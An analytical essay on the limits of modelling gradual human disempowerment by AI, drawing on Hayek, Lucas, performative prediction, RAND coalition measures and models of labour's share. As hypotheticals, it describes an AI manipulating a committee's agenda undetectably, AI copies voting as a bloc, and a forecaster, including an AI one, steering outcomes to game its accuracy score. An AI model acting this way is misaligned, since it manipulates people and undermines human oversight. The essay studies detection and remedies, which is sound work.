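Somebody has to run those tests of unaided work, and a model of lost skill also needs other facts, such as how much people delegate and how they react when they notice their skills slipping. These facts are scattered across thousands of workplaces, and nobody has written some of them down. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could collect knowledge of this kind. He was writing about economic planning, but his argument seems to apply to models of society too.

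### The knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) answered economists who thought a planning board could run an economy efficiently. He granted that if the board knew everyone's preferences and every available resource, the rest would be a matter of logic. But nobody has all that information, and much of it concerns particular places and moments. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half-empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics leave out such details because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important to a decision.

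Markets avoid the problem by using prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek's followers call the planner's difficulty the knowledge problem, a term Don Lavoie coined in 1985, according to Econlib.

We can know more than we can tell, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966. He called this tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip stays upright by steering into a curve, and for a given tilt the curve should be a quarter as sharp at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists could state this rule, and learning it would not help anyone ride. Accountants asked to explain how they spot a suspicious figure might tell a researcher equally little.

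In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek applied the argument to economists' own models. He said that economists often treat something as important because they can measure it, whereas physicists can usually measure whatever their theories treat as important. Economists can then accept a false theory with plenty of data over a true one with none. AccComp's managers could have made this mistake, since they could count errors but couldn't measure skill.

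Hayek thought the obstacle was gathering the facts, not a shortage of computing power. He compared society to a ball game between well-matched players. If we knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result, and a computer could easily do the sums. But we can't find out those facts.

### From planning an economy to modelling a harm

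Hayek's argument is weaker against modelling than against planning. A planner has to make specific decisions, such as which factory gets the tin. Someone studying the loss of skill only needs to know whether a profession as a whole can still do its work. They could test a sample of its members, much as a pollster interviews a thousand voters.

His reply to sampling was that, in what he called organised complexity, the outcome depends on how the individuals are connected as well as on what each is like. Two professions might have the same mix of experts and novices, but in one the experts train the novices and in the other they never meet. A random sample would give the same result for both, although only the first is likely to keep its skills. Researchers would also have to ask who trains whom, which is more work but possible.

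AccComp partly fits Hayek's account. The managers did not know how much the staff relied on the software, which is the kind of local fact he expected a central office to miss. But Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot because that person has the relevant knowledge, and the accountants did not know what they had forgotten. An outsider could have learned more by testing them than anyone at the company knew.

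They also had no price signal to warn them. A shortage of tin quickly raises its price, but a skill that people need only when the software fails has no obvious price while the software works. Experts' wages might rise once firms started looking for experts, but training new ones takes years. A follower of Hayek could answer that customers or insurers would pay extra for a firm that kept its skills up, but they would need the same measurements as the modeller to identify such firms.

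### Patterns without particulars

Hayek accepted models, and he praised algebra because it can describe the general character of a pattern even when nobody knows the numbers. He thought a theory of a complex system usually offers pattern prediction, which means predicting the kind of outcome but not its details. For example, someone who knows the rules of various ball games can soon tell which one is being played and what the players might do next, but can't predict the score.

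Hayek's best example, from his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, was Darwin's theory of evolution. The theory doesn't predict which species will exist in a million years, but it does rule things out. Hayek wrote that we would consider it refuted if horses suddenly began to have foals with wings. Hands (2018), in *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science*, reads Hayek's remarks on pattern prediction as essentially a case for this type of modelling.

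Of the five senses of capture, a model limited to pattern prediction can represent a mechanism, and can rank policies when the ranking depends only on the direction of the effects. It can't forecast how much harm will occur or when. For loss of skill, it might predict that when AI takes over a task and people stop practising it, they get worse at doing it alone, even though the finished work still looks good. Evidence could count against this prediction, although it gives no date or amount.

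The Norwegian colonoscopy trial looks like such evidence, because the experienced doctors showed no significant loss after working with AI. Someone who believed in the pattern could reasonably reply that the doctors never stopped practising, since they still carried out the procedures and the AI only pointed out growths. But a prediction can't fail if people can add a condition after every awkward result, so the conditions need to be on record before the results come in.

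Hayek's own economics had a similar weakness. He blamed lasting unemployment on wages and prices that were out of line with each other, but conceded that nobody could measure how far out of line they were or test the explanation statistically. He did say that a general rise in wages that caused no unemployment, with the money supply constant, would refute it. Believers in gradual disempowerment would make their case easier to assess if they also named a result that would refute it.

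*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* describes Hayek's limit as the difficulty of getting enough data to fill in theoretical models. But more data would not supply a term missing from the model, such as the reaction to lost skill that Park and colleagues left out. A model needs fewer facts to predict a pattern than to make a forecast, but it must still include the right causes.

### Has AI changed the argument?

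The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains how this could happen. AI can turn tacit knowledge into data, for example by learning from transcripts of experts at work, and it lets a central office process far more data than any human manager could. Even in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

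They put the argument into a model of a company with N branches. Suppose that headquarters can process information from K of them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination from the centre multiplies the value of a branch manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value the manager could obtain alone. If knowledge can't leave the branch, the company does better when local managers own the assets. Once knowledge can move, and if the branches are alike, central ownership is sure to do better when

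λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For 100 branches and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 branches, but only by more than 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Better information processing therefore makes it easier to justify central control.

Hayek's defenders answer that this does not address his argument. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines, citing Hayek, wrote that central planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, not because planners lack intelligence. DBx (2026), who quotes the company on the blog Cafe Hayek, adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, stress that a market is a process of discovery. People often learn what they would pay for something, or how cheaply they could make it, only when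 they have to trade, so this knowledge does not exist beforehand to be collected. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that the optimists blur different kinds of knowledge and dismiss unsolved problems as engineering details.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept some of these limits. They grant that AI may do worse than people at handling rare situations or unusual tastes, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

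The optimists have the better case where behaviour leaves a record. A company's logs can show how long an accountant looked at the software's answer before approving it, and AI can search millions of such records. But researchers can't tell from the logs whether she could have worked out the answer herself. An unused skill leaves no record, so they have to create that data by testing people.

Using AI to gather knowledge could also reduce the knowledge available to gather. Researchers at MIT describe a model in which accurate AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, even though their learning maintains the knowledge everyone shares. Past a threshold, that shared knowledge can collapse. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that central control could weaken people's incentives to build skills and concentrate political power. Using AI to make society easier to model might therefore cause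 some of the harms the model was supposed to study.

### What counts as one harm?

Even with every record available, a modeller has to decide what to count. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the probability depends on which event one has in mind. If each conversation with a chatbot has a chance p of causing harm, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here is what happens when p is one in a million:

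| Event: at least one harm in... | Probability | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| One person's year, at ten conversations a day | 0.36% | 0.004 |
| A million conversations | 63% | 1 |
| A billion conversations | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

A company could quote the top row and a critic the bottom row, and both would be right. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", where companies choose the definition that puts their system in a less regulated category. A company might also estimate the risk as zero because it has never recorded a harm, which would reward it for keeping few records. By a standard statistical rule, 1,000 conversations without harm show only that the rate of harm is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million harmless conversations.

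Structural harms are also hard to measure because the damage may not be a sum of small harms. None of the reports that AccComp's accountants failed to check did any damage by itself. The harm was that the firm could no longer do the work, so firms are a better unit to count than reports. Researchers could define the event as a firm being unable to complete last year's tax report within a month without its software, then test 200 firms to see how many fail. The one-month limit would be arbitrary, but it would be explicit, so others could try a different one.

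A model also needs a unit for severity. The usual choice is money, and courts sometimes put a price on a violated right. An EU court, for example, awarded someone €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred personal data abroad. But the Commission has said it couldn't put a monetary value on AI's impact on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead.

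A ranking of harms is often easier to defend than a price for each, but it limits what a model can calculate. With only a ranking, we can't work out whether a 50% chance of moderate harm is worse than a 10% chance of severe harm. If moderate harm counts as 2 and severe harm as 3, the expected harms are 1 and 0.3, so the first risk is worse. If severe harm counts as 100 instead, the second risk is worse, with an expected harm of 10. Both scales put severe harm above moderate harm, so the ranking gives no reason to choose one over the other.

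### Harmed compared with what?

Measuring a loss also requires a baseline, and diffuse harms usually have several possible ones. The OECD's average mathematics score fell 9 points between 2022 and 2025. That was only 4 or 5 points more than expected from the downward trend since 2003, and the decline was slower than the 15-point fall just before. The baseline we want is how the same students would have scored without chatbots, which none of these comparisons provides. Randomly giving some schools access to chatbots later than others would help to estimate it, but no such comparison is possible for a whole civilisation.

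It's also hard to identify the victims. If a profession loses its skills, each member may have saved time and earned more, while the people who eventually suffer may be clients who never used AI. Surveys that ask users whether AI has harmed them would miss those clients.

The largest harms are the hardest to put on a scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between AI's capabilities and society's ability to control them as a simple subtraction:

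G = C_AI − C_control

They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only conceptual shorthand. Suppose capability rises from 50 to 60 and control from 40 to 48, so the gap widens from 10 to 12. If we change only the unit, counting control in units half as large, control rises from 80 to 96 and its lead over capability grows from 30 to 36. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating to AI does not by itself show that people are disempowered, because they may still be able to replace the AI or take back the decision. A measure of disempowerment would therefore have to track who can decide, as well as who does the work.

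### Counting who can decide

Two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have proposed such a measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. They track three things:

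- how decisive coalitions are distributed
- how large the minimal coalitions are
- who belongs to the minimal coalitions, people or AI systems.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
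| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI takes a fifth of the seats but removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI seats, people can win without an AI's vote only if all three of them agree. With three AI seats, people need at least one AI's vote to win, while the AI systems can win on their own.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose power, and the measures help tell them apart. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, every minimal coalition is still human, but there are only three, with two members each. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. If two join the original five people, a majority is four out of seven, and only 5 of the 35 minimal coalitions are all human. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options people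 consider.

The formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Each member has a veto, because no group can be decisive without them, and nobody outside the coalition has any influence. This condition alone measures how concentrated power is, not whether humans have lost it. A committee of five people that requires unanimity meets the condition, although no AI is involved. If five AI systems decide by majority instead, there are ten minimal coalitions, so the condition is not met even though people have no say. Using the end state as a warning sign therefore also requires checking who belongs to the coalitions.

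An organisation can count seats without knowing everything its members know, which avoids much of Hayek's problem. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, and a seat count could support a clear rule of this kind. For example, if people must always be able to win without AI votes, a committee of five could have at most two AI seats. But the method works best where decisions are identifiable and voting rules are known. Nobody votes on labour's share of national income or on which ideas spread through a culture, and these make up much of the gradual disempowerment story.

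Counting seats also treats the votes as independent. Suppose two of the five seats belong to copies of the same model, which always vote together. They then need only one of the three people to agree with them. If each person votes by coin toss, the pair wins seven times in eight. Two AI systems that often disagreed would have much less influence, but the seat count would be the same.

### Power without a seat

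An AI can have a lot of influence without a vote. If five voters each independently follow its advice 80% of the time, a majority follows it 94% of the time, even though all ten of the possible three-person majorities are made up only of humans. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI influences outcomes. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision it handles.

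Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and staff override 50. They may have caught 45 of the errors, or they may have overridden at random and caught two or three. The override rate is 5% either way. To tell the difference, an auditor could insert recommendations known to be wrong and see how many the staff reject.

Control of the agenda can matter even more than advice. Suppose the five people on a committee must choose between options A, B and C, and have these preferences:

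| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | A | B | C |
| Two people | B | C | A |
| One person | C | A | B |

When people vote between two options at a time, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. An AI that chooses which two options they vote on can therefore get any result it is set up to favour. It can leave out C to make A win, A to make B win, or B to make C win. In each case, the people vote freely and a majority of them supports the result.

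Moon and Boudreaux's framework includes this danger as a pathway, but counting votes doesn't detect it. One remedy is to treat whoever draws up the shortlist as part of the coalition. If no option can win unless the AI lists it, the AI belongs to every decisive coalition, and the number of decisive all-human coalitions drops from ten to zero. If any member can add an option, the AI has no such veto and the number returns to ten, though members can make little use of that right if they don't know what the AI left out.

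Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways and says it would be practically invisible. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. To detect agenda control, an auditor would need a record of the options the AI considered and rejected. The record would omit options the AI never generated, so the auditor would also need to ask some people to list options before seeing the AI's.

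## Do a model's assumptions survive the changes it describes?

Even if auditors collected all of this, and a modeller had good measurements of skill, delegation and control over decisions, the measurements would describe how people behaved before anyone acted on the model. A new policy or a published forecast can change that behaviour. Advanced AI might even change what words such as "worker" and "owner" refer to.

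### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s, many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Past data showed this trade-off, known as the Phillips curve, and the large statistical models of the economy reproduced it. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these models could not show what would happen if a government tried to use the trade-off. Their equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes the equations too.

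In his example, sellers notice that their own price has risen but can't tell whether their product has become more valuable or all prices are going up. They guess that it is partly each, and produce a little more:

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here θ is the share of a surprise that sellers attribute to their own market, and β is how strongly they respond to it. Suppose θβ is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. If inflation jumps to 5%, output rises 1.5% above trend, and an economist with data from such episodes would find a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government keeps inflation at 5%, people come to expect it, the bracketed term falls to zero, and the extra output disappears.

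The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, θ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two start out equal, θ is a half, and erratic policy that triples σ² lowers it to a quarter. Sellers learn to attribute more of any price change to inflation, so the same surprise produces half as much extra output.

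Lucas thought the models forecast well over short periods, since people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations. He also thought economists could evaluate a policy if it followed a fixed rule that people understood. For example, firms that know a tax credit for investment is temporary will hurry to invest while it lasts. He calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect predicted by a method that treated it as permanent.

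The models of lost skill are open to the same criticism. In Park and colleagues' learning equation, at their baseline rates, people who do 60% of their tasks without AI end up with a skill of about 0.6. If a regulator required this, staff might meet the quota with their easiest tasks. If they learned half as much from each one, their skill would settle at about 0.2. Some practice would still be better than none, so the ranking of the two policies would hold, but the predicted skill would be about three times too high.

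### Can a forecast survive being published?

People can react to a forecast even if no policy changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, the forecast attracts drivers to it and is self-defeating. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

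A forecast can help make itself true or false, depending on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers cause bank runs, and hermits make traffic forecasts fail. A forecast that a profession will run short of experts could produce either response. Trackers would abandon their training because everyone else was leaving, while hermits would stay because scarce experts earn more. Jedlička's "social singularity" would be a self-defeating forecast on a large scale. Such reactions also make theories harder to test, since they can make a false prediction come true or a correct one fail.

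Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon also replied that year. They showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow in advance for how people will react to the forecast. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without sudden jumps, then at least one forecast will come true even though everyone has heard it.

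Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil stays inside the square and is never lifted.

For example, let harm be the share of a profession's firms that will fail next year's test of working without AI. Let p be the published forecast, and suppose that a higher forecast frightens more firms into practising:

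harm = 0.8 − 0.5p

If a forecaster ignores how firms will react and predicts that 80% will fail, only 40% do. A forecast p is accurate if it equals the share of firms that fail after reacting to it. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p gives p ≈ 0.533, so if the forecaster publishes 53.3%, about 53.3% of firms fail.

But the forecaster has to know the equation, including how many people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera calls this requirement stringent and points out that forecasters may never find the accurate forecast even if it exists. If firms react only half as strongly, harm is 0.8 − 0.25p and the accurate forecast is 0.64. If the forecaster still published 0.533, 66.7% of firms would fail.

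### Finding the right number by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know the equation could publish a forecast each year and use that year's actual harm as the next forecast. Here is what happens from a starting forecast of 0.30, first with the reaction above and then with one three times as strong (harm = 0.8 − 1.5p, but never below zero).

| Year | Forecast, mild reaction | Forecast, strong reaction |
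|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With the mild reaction, the error halves every year. With the strong one, a forecast of 0.32 would be accurate, and the forecaster starts very close to it, but each revision increases the error. From year 9, the forecast alternates between 0 and 0.8 forever.

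Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced. They call this performative prediction, after an earlier paper that shares its main title with the survey, *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model back. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

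ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is how sharply the penalty for errors rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β is how much a change in the data alters the pressure to adjust the model. For a single forecast with a squared-error penalty, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. The mild reaction, at 0.5, meets this condition, but the strong one, at 1.5, doesn't.

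A model can be stable even if a different model, used in its place, would have made smaller errors on the data it generated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models generate never contradict them. They also distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from steering, which means pushing the world towards something easier to predict.

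Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can encourage them to steer the outcome. Suppose a training college's chance of closing is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast, because applicants avoid a college they expect to close. The accurate forecast is 40%. Under a squared-error penalty, a forecaster can expect to lose 0.24 points by publishing 40% but only 0.20 by publishing 0%, although the real chance would then be 20%. As a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains, a forecaster can gain both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a remedy for AI forecasters in which the AI treats the outcome's probability as fixed while choosing its forecast, then repeats the process. If the forecasts converge, the final one is honest, and the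 AI has not chosen among possible futures to improve its score.

### When no accurate forecast exists

An accurate forecast is no longer guaranteed to be possible if the reaction to it includes a sudden jump. Suppose harm will be 0.8 if the government does nothing and 0.1 if it steps in, and that it will step in if the forecast is 0.5 or more. No published forecast can then be right, however much the forecaster knows, because any forecast below 0.5 leads to harm of 0.8 and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to harm of 0.1.

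Such jumps may be common. Governments pass a law or don't, and regulators write rules with thresholds. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel for the view that reactions in society are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a case from Wisconsin in which the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. Even without a policy threshold, an accurate forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may be impossible in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

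The government could remove the jump by phasing in its response. If harm fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.1 as the forecast rose from 0.45 to 0.55, a forecast of 0.494 would be accurate. But harm would change seven times as fast as the forecast, so a forecaster could not reach it by revising the forecast each year.

Another possible solution is to choose forecasts at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can be stable however people respond, even where no single model is. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that randomised forecasts can also match outcomes on average. In the threshold example, a forecaster could publish 0.49 56% of the time and 0.50 the rest. The forecasts and the harm would then both average about 0.49, but harm would be 0.8 or 0.1 each time, so every forecast would be far off. Perdomo also proves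 that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what happens. Matching outcomes on average may be good enough for a school system with thousands of students, but a society goes through gradual disempowerment at most once, so it has no repeated outcomes to average.

More simply, a forecaster can publish two conditional forecasts, that harm will be 0.8 if the government does nothing and 0.1 if it steps in. The government can respond however it likes without making either forecast false, as long as firms don't also react to them. This approach is close to Lucas's advice to compare announced rules. The forecaster no longer predicts what will happen but can still rank the policies. However, only one of the two forecasts is ever tested, because the government either steps in or doesn't.

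### What nobody knows yet

All of these answers assume that the forecaster can list the possible outcomes and only has to find the right number. The philosopher Karl Popper doubted this. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it. It follows that nobody can predict the course of history. This argument doesn't depend on people hearing the forecast, and AI makes its first premise especially plausible.

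The second premise is true of a discovery's content but not always of its effects. A forecaster can expect computer chips to get cheaper without knowing how to make the cheaper ones. Popper also accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and most of the models of lost skill make only this kind of prediction. His argument is more of a problem for a model that has to include things people have not invented yet. For example, a modeller can assume that AI will one day do every job, but cannot write equations for ways people might respond that no one has thought of yet, such as new kinds of ownership, new laws or new forms of protest.

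Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related argument about economics in February 2026. An economic model reduces an enormously complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. In his view, the equations are usually right and the hard part is choosing what to reduce the world to. Economists made those choices for an economy of humans, and he thinks advanced AI would undermine several of them:

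- Stable preferences. Economists usually take what people want as given. But parents can easily change what a five-year-old wants, often just by explaining the consequences, and AI systems might one day have a similar advantage over adults.
- Property rights. A right to property is often an entry in a database that a state is willing and able to enforce. A model that takes property for granted therefore also takes a good deal about politics for granted.
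- Capital and labour. A tractor is capital because people own it and it makes few decisions. A farmer is labour because nobody can own or copy one. An AI system could be owned and copied like a tractor but learn and decide like a farmer.

A model can stay true but stop being useful, as a familiar argument about jobs shows. According to the principle of comparative advantage, people will have work even if AI is better at everything, because an AI that does one job can't do another at the same time. But if the owner can start a second copy, AI can do both jobs for only the added price of running that copy. Kulveit suggests that human labour might then keep a positive value but be worth one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

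### Ten assumptions at 60%

Kulveit also gives an example in which an analysis ignores ten considerations, any of which could reverse its result, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten views are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

That calculation treats the ten assumptions as independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out to be a fairly ordinary technology or a radical one, and each assumption has a 90% chance of being right in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 17%, nearly thirty times higher. If the ten were always either all right or all wrong, it would be 60%. But Kulveit notes that some models combine assumptions that contradict each other, and then the chance is zero.

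The result also depends on how many of the assumptions a conclusion needs. If it needs only three, even the calculation that treats them as independent gives 22%. A conclusion can also be true when the analysis behind it fails. The 0.6% is therefore better read as a warning about long lists of unexamined assumptions than as an estimate for any particular model.

Kulveit considers two strategies legitimate. Economists can follow each consideration wherever it leads, from property to government to military force, and assign probabilities to the possibilities. Or they can model one part of the problem and state clearly where the model applies. He objects to presenting such a partial model as if it were the broader analysis, a habit that helps explain how models persuade people.

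### An economy that would not miss us

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is a good test of the narrow strategy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, explicitly assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute will grow without limit.

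The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work that people do, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, doesn't. If only people did some bottleneck task, the fixed number of people would hold back everything else, so it would eventually pay to add compute to that task too. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated, at least in part.

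From then on, a person who does a unit of work simply frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. If each unit of compute produces output worth A, the person's work is worth Aα. Adding everyone up gives

output = A × (Q + human compute)

where human compute is the amount needed to replace all human workers. (Supplementary work that stays with people adds another term, but it pays them even less than the cost of automating it.) In a competitive market, wages equal what people add, so labour's share of income can't exceed

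human compute / (Q + human compute)

This tends to zero as Q grows. In the following table, A and human compute both equal 1, and all work is bottleneck work.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Output lost if half of all workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages in the table stay the same while everything else grows. Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for something scarce, such as land or energy, although he expects AI to expand the supply of both. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal. If the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than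 extra compute, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with that worker's skill could do.

The last column represents one part of gradual disempowerment very well, because it shows how people could lose the power to strike without anyone becoming poorer, but it doesn't show when this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations per second. His range for replacing one person is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so replacing eight billion people would take between 8,000 and eight million times the computing power in the world.

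### Which conclusions survive?

Some economists accept Kulveit's criticism. One told him that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so cautious variations on old models are much easier to publish. Another respondent asked which conclusions fail once AI systems consume things or shape what people want, since predictions of rapid growth and a shrinking labour share seem to hold in either case.

Restrepo's model largely supports that reply. His result comes from how the economy produces things, so it hardly matters who consumes them. The result depends much more on whether computers can replace all bottleneck work. Restrepo considers the objection that some jobs need a human touch, and answers that enough compute could make up for its absence. If he is wrong, and people always spend a fifth of their income on care that only humans can provide, labour's share of income can't fall below 20%.

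How we divide income between capital and labour affects the wording of the result more than its substance. If AI systems owned themselves and earned wages, a statistician might count their income as labour income. Labour's share would then rise towards 100%, even though people's share would still fall towards zero. It is therefore safer to state the result in terms of people's share of income.

Predictions about the owners of AI are less secure. In Restrepo's model, almost all income goes to them. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) starts from the Marxist assumption that only human labour creates surplus value, the source of profit. On that assumption, the rate of profit tends towards zero if AI replaces labour faster than new kinds of human work appear. Suppose a firm spends 90 on machines and materials and 10 on wages, and its workers create a surplus equal to their wages.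 Its rate of profit is 10%. If it spends 99 and 1 instead, the rate is 1%. In both models, human labour's role in production shrinks, but they make opposite predictions about profit because they assume different sources for it.

### The missing politics

Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision making, national security and policing. In his model, all of these are eventually automated. Compute would then help enforce the property rights that the model assumes, and would guard the border of any zone without AI, but the model doesn't include anyone who directs this work.

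He does discuss remedies for the concentration of income. A government could pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. Either would solve poverty. But both need a government that still listens to people whose work it no longer needs, and Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that governments will stop listening.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called "A-corps" for AI agents, and considers the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment. It replies that the money from automation has to go somewhere, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political, since people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The example of retired people gives this reply some support, since they do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians are careful not to upset them. But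 they live in societies that still need workers, soldiers and police, many of whom are their children. Nobody knows whether votes would have as much influence if a state no longer needed workers, soldiers or police.

Economists could broaden the model to include this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) partly does so by including a "resource leak" to AI and predator-prey dynamics between kinds of capital. Restrepo's model would need at least one more equation, linking labour's share of income to people's influence over the state. The oil states that Kulveit and colleagues mention offer only mixed evidence about that link, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and its government still responds to its citizens. So the equation would probably need a term for the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

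## Does a model give weak conclusions false authority?

Restrepo states his model's assumptions, but a minister who hears only that AI won't lower total wages may never learn that the result depends on property rights being enforced. Kulveit has complained that caveats like this get lost in retelling. Critics of modelling make the more serious charge that a model can make a contestable judgement look like a technical result, determine who counts as qualified to join the debate, and make whatever it omits look unimportant, in which case a poor model of structural harm could be worse than none.

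The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why officials want this kind of authority. Officials under attack can't rely on their own judgement the way publicly trusted ones can, so they need decisions that seem to follow from impersonal rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict rules for weighing costs and benefits largely because railways, power companies and rival agencies were fighting its dams. The rules also did some good, because they limited what the engineers could approve.

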